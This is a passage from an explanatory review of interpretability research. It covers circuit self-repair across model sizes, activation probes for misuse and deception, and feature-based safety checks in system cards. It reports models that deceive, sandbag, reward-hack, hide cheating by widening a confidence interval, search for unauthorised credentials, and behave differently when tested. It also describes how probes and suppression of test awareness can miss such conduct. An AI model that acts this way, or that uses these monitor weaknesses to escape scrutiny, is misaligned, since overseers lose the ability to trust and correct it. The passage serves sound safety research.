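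The trend also appears in a second model family, OPT. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the part left after release grew across four OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, although this comparison leaves out the backup response and normalization. Gupta and colleagues also damaged the retrieval heads by quantization, which stores weights less precisely but leaves the heads running. The harm rose from 41% of the deficit in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest, and from 55% to 91% in Pythia, with some variation at sizes in between. The 410M model repaired all the damage from zeroing but less than half of the damage from quantization, so repair depends on the kind of damage as well as on model size. When Gupta and colleagues pruned half of all heads at random, repair showed no steady trend with model size.

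### Why larger models might repair less

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models promote the right name too strongly and then reduce its lead through suppression, which leaves a lot of suppression that can be lifted when the retrieval heads fail. They measured the right name's lead after each layer. It rose above its final value and then fell back in the four smaller models, but peaked at the output in the two largest. The suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model.

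The explanation fits the smallest and largest models better than those in between. The 1B and 1.4B models also overshoot, but they repaired their damage with almost no release. Between 1.4B and 2.8B, the change is in the backup response, which falls from 0.75 to 0.18. Overshoot and suppression broadly rise and fall together during training, but Gupta and colleagues did not intervene on either. The overshoot also disappears from the average when they compare the right name with the whole vocabulary instead of the other name.

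The larger models also still have backups. In the 12B model, the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 heads that responded most helpfully at their normal outputs, harm rose by 0.30 logits. In the 2.8B model, the same test raised it by 0.84. Helpful responses may therefore still occur in large models while changes in other heads cancel much of them. Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility but have not tested it.

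Less repair makes ablation more informative, because the harm from removing a head is closer to the head's direct effect. It doesn't mean that fewer heads are involved in retrieval. The number of retrieval heads rose from 98 in the 410M model to 389 in the 12B model, and their share of all heads stayed between 21% and 28% in all six models.

### Counting the heads behind one function

Earlier work also found that circuits grow with model size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the model's performance. The number of attention heads and MLP blocks in the circuit correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9, depending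 on the task. Pythia has only six model sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the strongest of the four clearly does.

Tigges and colleagues' more solid result is that the method of solving a task changes less than the components that carry it out. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads contributed most to solving IOI, but individual heads gained and lost these roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady. Even the roles aren't entirely fixed. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia on this task by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in Gupta and colleagues'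 accounts they mostly reduce the right name's lead over the wrong one.

Xu (2026) reports in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that circuits stay small as models grow. Xu counted induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A head counted if its attention to that following token was at least 50 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly.

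| Model | Induction heads | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124M | 3–6 | 144 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 384 | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
| OLMo-1B | 3 | 256 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE (1B active, 7B in total) | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that induction circuits grow more slowly than the number of heads, but the two Pythia models don't fit that conclusion. Pythia's designers gave the 1B model wider heads but only a third as many as the 410M model, and the 1B model's induction circuit is smaller roughly in proportion.

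The counts also depend on the cutoff. Pythia-1B has 6 induction heads with a cutoff of 30 and 11 with a cutoff of 10. In OLMo-1B, two heads with scores above 100 account for nearly the whole effect.

The test is weak. OLMo-1B got only 20 of the 2,000 test sequences (1%) right before the ablation and one after it. In Pythia-1B, which started at 4%, zeroing 11 random heads in the same layers raised accuracy to 36% with one set of heads and to an average of 8% with eight others. The intact Pythia-1B can evidently copy much better than its score suggests, so removing heads can either reveal a model's ability to copy or destroy it.

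### Results that point the other way

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used a better measure of the same function. Each model read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the measure was how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Wang ablated the five heads with the strongest induction pattern and, in a separate test, ablated a larger group of heads with those five left in place. An algorithm had chosen the larger group from the weights alone, by looking for heads whose outputs line up with other heads' inputs.

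| Model | All heads | Copying lost without the five heads | Size of group | Copying lost without the rest of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 72.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 75.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 102.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 92.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 96.9% |

(A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original.)

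As the GPT-2 models get larger, the five heads go from accounting for most of the copying ability to almost none of it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reaches the opposite conclusion, because removing five heads lowered larger models' scores on mathematics and code more than smaller models' scores. The two results needn't conflict, since localization may change with model size differently for copying than for mathematics.

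Wang also chose the five heads by where they attend. If attention patterns are a poorer guide to importance in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, the search missed important heads in GPT-2 medium, and the ability may be no more spread out there. The loss is much larger in Pythia-2.8B than in GPT-2 large, which again shows that size alone does not determine how localized the ability is. The group results are also less informative in larger models, because the group in Pythia-2.8B contains 43% of all heads.

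Chen and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that larger models should have more valid circuits for each task, because the number of possible subgraphs grows very rapidly with depth and width. The number of possible subgraphs does grow that way, but their main experiments used only GPT-2 small, so they don't show how the number of valid circuits changes with model size.

### What else changes along with size

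In *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), the trend with model size depends on which facts are tested. Venkatesh counted how many attention heads had to be removed, most important first, before a model lost 80% of its performance on factual recall. When each model was tested on the facts it knew, the count fell from 135 in Pythia-160M to 36 in Pythia-1.4B and 4 in Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that knowledge becomes far more localized as models grow. On 84 easier facts that all three models knew, the counts were 135, 50 and 93, which show no steady trend. Larger models can answer harder questions, and removing heads may disrupt those answers more easily.

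Venkatesh mainly claims that architecture matters more than size. Qwen2.5 models lost 80% of their performance on every task after one to six ablations, whereas Pythia models needed between two and 135. These counts are not directly comparable, because six or seven heads share each set of keys and values in Qwen2.5, so zeroing one set disables them all, while in Pythia it disables only one head. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer both for picking names and for recalling facts. This looks more like general-purpose processing, as in the universal heads described earlier, than two localized abilities. The families also differ in training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

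Baselines differ between studies as well. Pythia-6.9B favoured the correct name by only 0.55 logits on Venkatesh's IOI prompts, compared with 3.95 on Gupta and colleagues' prompts. An ablation that reduces a 0.55-logit lead by 0.44 logits counts as 80% damage.

Comparing models within one family removes only some of these problems. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the larger models had much less training for their size, with about 25 tokens per parameter for the 12B model and 730 for the 410M model. This could affect the comparison, because Gupta and colleagues' checkpoints show that suppression changes during training.

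Models can also differ by chance, and most studies examine only one trained model per size. Xu trained the same 51-million-parameter model with six random seeds on a task of recalling a codeword. With one seed, four heads in the first layer accounted for nearly all of the model's performance, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers had little effect. With another seed, heads in the first layer and in the last two layers all mattered. Since models of the same size can differ this much, a difference between one small model and one large model may have nothing to do with size.

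Zeroing a component may not be the same intervention at every model size. Gupta and colleagues matched the deficit, but this doesn't match what Ahmad and colleagues call the dose. If zeroing does more than remove a signal, and the excess is greater in larger models, later components' responses may level off, making those models appear to repair less. Quantization shows a similar trend, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result.

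### The largest models tested

Controlled comparisons of the same function across sizes mostly stop at 12 to 14 billion parameters, but causal tests on single models have used larger models. Venkatesh cites a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which standard circuit methods still worked but the researchers only partly understood the components they found. Han and colleagues studied task neurons in models of up to 123 billion parameters and found no steady trend from 24 billion upwards. The largest model in any of these tests is Command A+, with 218 billion parameters, in which Salomone and colleagues masked experts.

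The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their current models, so outsiders cannot calculate the remaining gap. Among open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters in 2025, more than four times as many as Command A+.

The difference between the tasks studied and the abilities of larger models may matter more than the difference in parameter count. The clearest scaling result relies on matching damage across model sizes, which requires a task that the smallest model already does well, such as choosing between two names. This method cannot be applied to abilities that appear only in large models, because they have no small-model baseline.

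## Monitors that read internal activations

A developer can monitor a deployed model for misuse or deception without knowing which heads or neurons produce the behavior. The usual tool is an activation monitor, a probe that scores the model's internal activations as it runs and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Such a probe requires less localization than most of the ablation studies were looking for.

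### From activations to an alarm

A basic probe takes five steps to build:

1. Collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.
2. Run the model on them and save the residual stream vector **h***ₜ* at each token *t* in one chosen layer.
3. Give each token the score *sₜ* = **w** · **h***ₜ* + *b*, and pool the token scores into one score for the text, for example by averaging them.
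4. Fit the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that harmful texts score high and harmless ones score low. Logistic regression is the standard method.
5. Choose a threshold using harmless texts left out of training. To tolerate false alarms on 1% of them, set it at the score that only 1% exceed.

Suppose **w** is (2, −1), *b* is −1, and a three-token request has the activations (0.5, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 1). The token scores are −1, 4 and 0, with a mean of 1. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe flags the request. But if the request also contains 97 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the mean falls to −0.94 and the probe misses it.

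Taking the highest token score instead of the mean would still catch the request, but it causes false alarms on long texts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe flags about 10% of harmless texts with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 1,000.

Attention probes are a compromise. They learn a second vector **q** that decides how much each token counts:

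$$s=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h_t)+b,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf h_t}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf h_j}}$$

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared ways of pooling activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. Attention and plain averaging were both among the best, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Google found with Gemini that averaging does much worse on very long prompts.

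### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful use is rare, so even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 93% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the rest. It raises 93 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 540 is real. With a higher threshold, it might catch only 60% of the harmful conversations but flag just 0.05% of the others. That gives 60 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so about one in nine is real. (All these numbers are invented.)

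Many studies report only AUROC (the AUC used earlier). This is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on how rare harm is, and it averages over all thresholds, including ones no developer could use. An AUROC of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks a probe catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

Developers can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm only triggers a closer look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During a month of tests on live traffic, a linear probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system based its final decision on a weighted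 average of both scores and would have refused 0.05% of queries.

### What a probe needs from the model

The probe's score has to separate the two kinds of text at the place where the probe reads activations. This requires representational localization but not causal localization.

Suppose 500 heads and MLP blocks each add the same small amount along **w** to the residual stream. Ablating any one of them would lower the signal by 0.2%, so the behaviour would count as distributed under nearly every ablation test. But a probe could read the sum of all 500 contributions from one residual stream vector. Conversely, one head in layer 25 might carry out a behaviour alone, and a probe in layer 10 would miss it unless the activations there already contained evidence of it.

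The direction a probe reads doesn't have to affect the output. In Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, for example, a researcher could use the motion direction to monitor the motion signal but not to control the network. The monitor would work only as long as activity along that direction stayed correlated with the signal.

Redundancy, which makes ablations hard to interpret, can help a probe. If four places carry the same signal with independent errors, averaging them halves the noise. Averaging neighbouring layers reduces it less, because the residual stream carries most of its content, including errors, from one layer to the next. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) gives the similarity between neighbouring layers as its reason for reading only every second layer.

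Much of the information a monitor uses may also be in the text itself. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to tell whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. The monitors were small sets of extra weights that could draw on the model's whole record of the conversation, which made them more powerful than linear probes. On four models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, monitors trained on the original run had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Other monitors used only the activations the model produced when it was given the same conversation repackaged as a single user message, and had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97.

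The original run had a consistent advantage of at most 0.014 over the best substitute. So these monitors relied mostly on information that the model can recompute from the text, and very little on information found only in the activations from the original decision. This is no problem when the harm is in the text, as with a request for help with a cyberattack. It is more worrying for deception, because the same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another.

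### Probes in production

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the probes it now uses in Gemini products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read one layer from the middle of the model. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including prompts with an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They chose thresholds with a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. These are some of the results:

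| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Maximum score for each of 20 heads, summed | 0.0% | 82.1% | 7.6% | 38.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
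| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

The first and fourth rows show the two failures in the earlier example. All the probes read the same model, so the information was there, but they differed in how they combined it and in their training data. The ten-token version, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further work, costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted model. When they passed the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. On its own, that probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

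Smaller changes in the data can also make a probe unreliable. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper attributes the drop to probes learning superficial patterns.

Among these studies, the largest model with a published production-style probe is Reflection AI's Beam, with 501 billion parameters. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It has about 350,000 weights and a memory that it updates at each token. They trained it on about a million labelled chunks of conversations, mostly sessions in which the model acts as an agent. Labelling chunks instead of whole sessions made the probe better at locating harm within a session, although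 session labels were better for detecting whether a session contained any harm.

They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. A text monitor using the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of the chunks. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the same language-model process labelled both its training data and the test data. But in attacks by an outside red team, the probe would also have cut the share of attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm from 8.3% to 0.6%, though the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

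At the same threshold, the probe's false-alarm rate was 0.6% on ordinary coding sessions and 5.7% on harmless questions about cybersecurity. A developer who sets a threshold using one kind of traffic therefore can't assume the same false-alarm rate on another.

### Detecting deception

Deception is harder to detect than misuse because it depends on what the model believes as well as on what it writes. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on cases where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, which were unlike the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that logistic regression was the best of several methods at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text. This is easier than telling lies from honest answers to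 the same questions, because unrelated text differs from deceptive responses in many other ways.

Later tests were less encouraging. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one collection of honest and deceptive responses from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested them on four other kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths in the network. The last two columns are for a probe trained on half of each test set, which shows roughly how readable that kind of lie is:

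| Kind of lie | Transferred, 20% depth | Transferred, 66% depth | Trained on that lie, 20% | Trained on that lie, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

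An AUROC of 0.14 means that the transferred probe scored the lie lower than the honest answer 86% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. A probe trained on that kind of lie could separate the two almost perfectly, but it read the activations after a follow-up question, so the comparison isn't exact. The model represents these lies in a way that a probe can read, but not along the direction that the transferred probe learned.

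Probes matched to one kind of deception may therefore work better than a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032 over a baseline, while picking the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because those probes were picked using the test results. The wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation between probes, more than the layer or the training data did.

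A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have detected the template. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report a clear case in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, where the detectors had learned to recognize which model wrote a text. These detectors read numerical representations of the text, not the model's activations. They caught 89% of deceptive responses when the data came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive responses came from the same model.

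### Newer deception probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve the transfer problem by training probes on more varied data. They used up to 153,000 conversations from 28 sources. The text of each conversation shows whether its last statement is false. They tested the probes on agents told to pursue a hidden side task. After each of an agent's actions, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

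The best probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a Kimi K3 monitor did. Every detector's threshold was set on the test data, so these rates probably wouldn't hold exactly in use. Results were still improving at the full 153,000 conversations.

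They also tested models trained to have a secret goal and deny it. For five of eight such models, the probes separated false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997. The two sets of questions name different goals, so a probe could be responding to the topic. In another test, two models denied having the same goal, and only one was lying. The AUROC was 0.995, but a probe could be responding to other differences between the models, as in the study by Lin and colleagues. The two tests have different weaknesses, so together they are fairly good evidence that the probes detect something about the lie. Comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the follow-up question did about as well across the eight models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

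How well a probe detects false statements can depend heavily on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to enterprise customers but not to free users, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users.

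In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The detectors they tested, including Apollo's probe and a new one, did much worse when models had been trained to lie than when they were prompted to. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same trained models, so their better results probably come from their larger dataset and more flexible probes. One of the seven was still hard to classify, with an AUROC of 0.63.

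### One layer or many

In Moustafa and colleagues' results, moving the probe from 20% to 66% of the way through the network improved detection of two kinds of lie and made detection of a third much worse. But a probe trained on that third kind did slightly better at the deeper layer. Detection got worse because the direction learned from other lies transferred less well there, not because the information was harder to read. A poor score at one layer therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks the information.

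A probe that reads every layer avoids the need to choose one. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe let through about 1.4% of jailbreaks when it read all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers, and more when it read fewer. Other studies find smaller gains or none. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on all layers did about as well as those on a single layer 80% of the way through the model. Small neural network probes did worse when they read all layers.

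The number of labels may explain part of the disagreement. On a 7-billion-parameter model, an all-layer linear probe has 100,352 weights to fit, while a single-layer one has 3,584. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained both kinds on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to tell true statements from false ones. The single-layer probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe was better with more. The all-layer probe also scored every token, while the single-layer probe scored only the last, so the number of layers may not account for the whole difference.

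### Probe accuracy and model size

Wu and Wei also provide the most systematic evidence on size. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and between 32 and a million labels. The examples came in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and a copy with the wrong answer swapped in. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, and fitted this formula to the all-layer probes:

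$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N},\qquad E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *D* is the number of labels, and *E*(*N*) is the error with unlimited labels. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.15, α is 0.22 and *B* is 3,400. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.14 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for one ten times larger. Probes on larger models have lower error and need fewer labels to get close to *E*(*N*). Each doubling in model size multiplied *E*(*N*) by 0.76 to 0.93, depending on the model family.

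The trend held on all six tasks, which included jailbreaks and sycophancy. Formulas fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the next size's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. However, part of the improvement may come from larger models having learned more facts. A model that has never learned where someone was born can't represent a false claim about it as false, however easy its activations are to read. The test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results don't show that transfer improves with size.

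Studies of deception mostly find that detectors work better on larger or more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four of their detectors got better at catching prompted lies as the models became more capable. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, FAR.AI reports stronger detectors for larger Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family than on the rest.

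Probe accuracy does not always improve steadily with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained probes on Pythia models to recover a pairing stated earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was close to chance for the models with 160 and 410 million parameters and between 0.65 and 0.71 for all models with a billion or more. The probes always read the middle layer, so they may have missed further gains at other layers in the larger models.

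So far, there is no sign that probes fail because models grow. The ablation results are more mixed, but the two findings are compatible, since a larger model could spread a computation over more heads and still represent its result more clearly. Good probe results on one model don't guarantee good results on its successor, because developers have to train a new probe for each model, and a model's training can weaken a signal that a monitor relies on.

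Evidence is scarcest for the case that matters most, a capable model that deceives people without being prompted or specially trained to do so. *Difficulties with evaluating a deception detector*, by a Google DeepMind team, argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need, which are ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained to lie in earlier studies may not have believed that what they said was false, so a probe that didn't flag them as deceptive could have been right.

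## Safety checks that rely on particular components or features

A probe needs a readable signal, but it doesn't matter which parts of the model produce it. Some other safety checks depend on causal localization. In these checks, developers infer that a behaviour is absent because certain features or components are inactive, or because suppressing them changes nothing. That inference fails if the model can produce the behaviour without those parts.

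Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic first used these tests to examine a model's internal workings with interpretability tools in 2025, for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*.

### Watching named features

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how researchers watched sparse autoencoder (SAE) features while the model was in training:

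1. They trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. An automated pipeline used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for a list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended).
3. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
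4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and dropped those where the feature fired for dull reasons, such as the model reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying ones.

The pipeline found real problems. For example, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched a file system for the criteria that would decide its score. Findings like this don't require complete coverage, because a person can read the flagged transcript and judge it.

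An inactive feature is harder to interpret than an active one. An early version of the model was told not to read certain records, but it ran too broad a search and saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search was an accident. That is plausible, since features related to cheating were strongly active once the answer appeared, but it assumes that a plan to cheat would have activated one of the features the researchers looked at.

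A concept's name is also a poor guide to whether it belongs on the list of warning signs. To find out what drives destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic steered a model by adding vectors for various concepts to its residual stream. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while those for frustration and paranoia made them less likely.

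A feature's activation is also not a simple measure of risk. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Strengthening its "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the searching, often because the model refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced it, because the model no longer considered that approach. Low activation could therefore mean that an action is harmless, or that the model doesn't represent a harmful action as unsafe.

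Checking for even one behaviour may require monitoring many features. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* compares responses in which a model hides a planted objective with responses in which it admits to it. If 43 features fired independently and each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, a check that flagged a transcript whenever any of them fired would flag about 35% of ordinary transcripts.

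### Describing activations in words

In its newer system cards, Anthropic uses a method that doesn't need a fixed list of features. A natural language autoencoder turns the activations at each token into a short description, and a Claude-based investigator looks for descriptions that conflict with what the model wrote or include something it didn't write.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 groups the findings into six themes. In one case, the model counted a receipt twice while auditing expenses. The descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model's visible reasoning mentioned a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists ten patterns, including fabricated results and user approval that nobody had given. Anthropic concluded that these patterns were consistent with earlier models and did not indicate significant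 misalignment.

For both models, the activations came from an early snapshot, not the released version. The investigator also worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it was unlikely to examine misconduct that left no outward trace. The descriptions can also be wrong. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warned that an earlier version of the tool may invent details.

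### Suppressing awareness of the test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. To check for this, researchers can suppress its evaluation awareness, meaning its internal representation of being tested, and run the test again:

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\alpha\mathbf v$$

Here **h** is the residual stream vector and α is the strength of the suppression. The vector **v** is usually the average difference in activations between prompts that suggest a test and similar prompts that don't. If misbehaviour increases under suppression, the original test may have made the model look safer than it is. If it doesn't, the developer may conclude that awareness of being tested was not reducing misbehaviour, but this follows only if **v** captures every way that awareness affects behaviour.

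Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often after its internal representations of being tested were suppressed, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports a rise in misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) partly uncovered sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in Llama-3.3-70B by steering with sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations.

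In Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three vectors representing test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression. Anthropic also steered with vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving, to check whether steering alone would change behaviour.

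The null results are less reassuring than they look, because suppression may not have removed the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppression made that model mention tests less often but had little effect on awareness it didn't mention. In Mythos Preview, two ways of detecting test awareness, a probe built from contrasting prompts and descriptions of the model's activations, agreed only weakly. Researchers can't simply suppress the awareness more strongly, because Anthropic already used roughly the greatest strength that didn't cause strange outputs.

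When suppressing a vector barely changes behaviour, strengthening it can show whether it affects behaviour at all. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness left a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while strengthening awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The vector could therefore influence behaviour, but there may have been little awareness to suppress, since only 0.8% of responses contained words indicating it before steering.

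An increase in misbehaviour is also ambiguous. Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase in Opus 4.6. The model might cooperate more with misuse in real deployment than in tests, or asking "is this a test?" might be part of how it recognizes misuse in any setting. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of turns in its behavioural tests but only about 0.3% of turns in internal coding sessions. This makes the second explanation less likely for routine work, but those sessions provide little evidence about how the model responds to real attempts at misuse.

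Suppression may also target the wrong representation. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that six models made safe choices less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's objective shifted their results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. Suppressing a model's representation that it is being tested might therefore leave in place its more influential guess about the test's purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues that different kinds of awareness have different effects, so reducing the overall level is an unreliable goal.

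The newest models make the problem more pressing. Anthropic's method linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of behavioural test transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the model's system card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes its behaviour. The internal analysis sections of the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards report no suppression experiments either.

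### Tracing one output with an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces a single output back through the features that contributed to it. Researchers approximate the model's MLP blocks with sparse features, then hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate each feature's contribution to later features and to the output. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of that activation adds 0.5 to a later feature, the edge between them has a weight of 1. The graph also includes error nodes, which represent whatever the sparse features don't reproduce.

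An auditor could use an attribution graph to check whether an answer came from the relevant facts or from a guess about what the user wants to hear. This works best for explaining a behaviour the auditor has already seen. If no deception feature appears in the graph, deceptive processing could still be in the part the features don't explain. In a hypothetical case, features might account for 4 of the 5 logits behind an answer and error nodes for the other 1. A graph also covers only one prompt, and the same task can have several faithful circuits.

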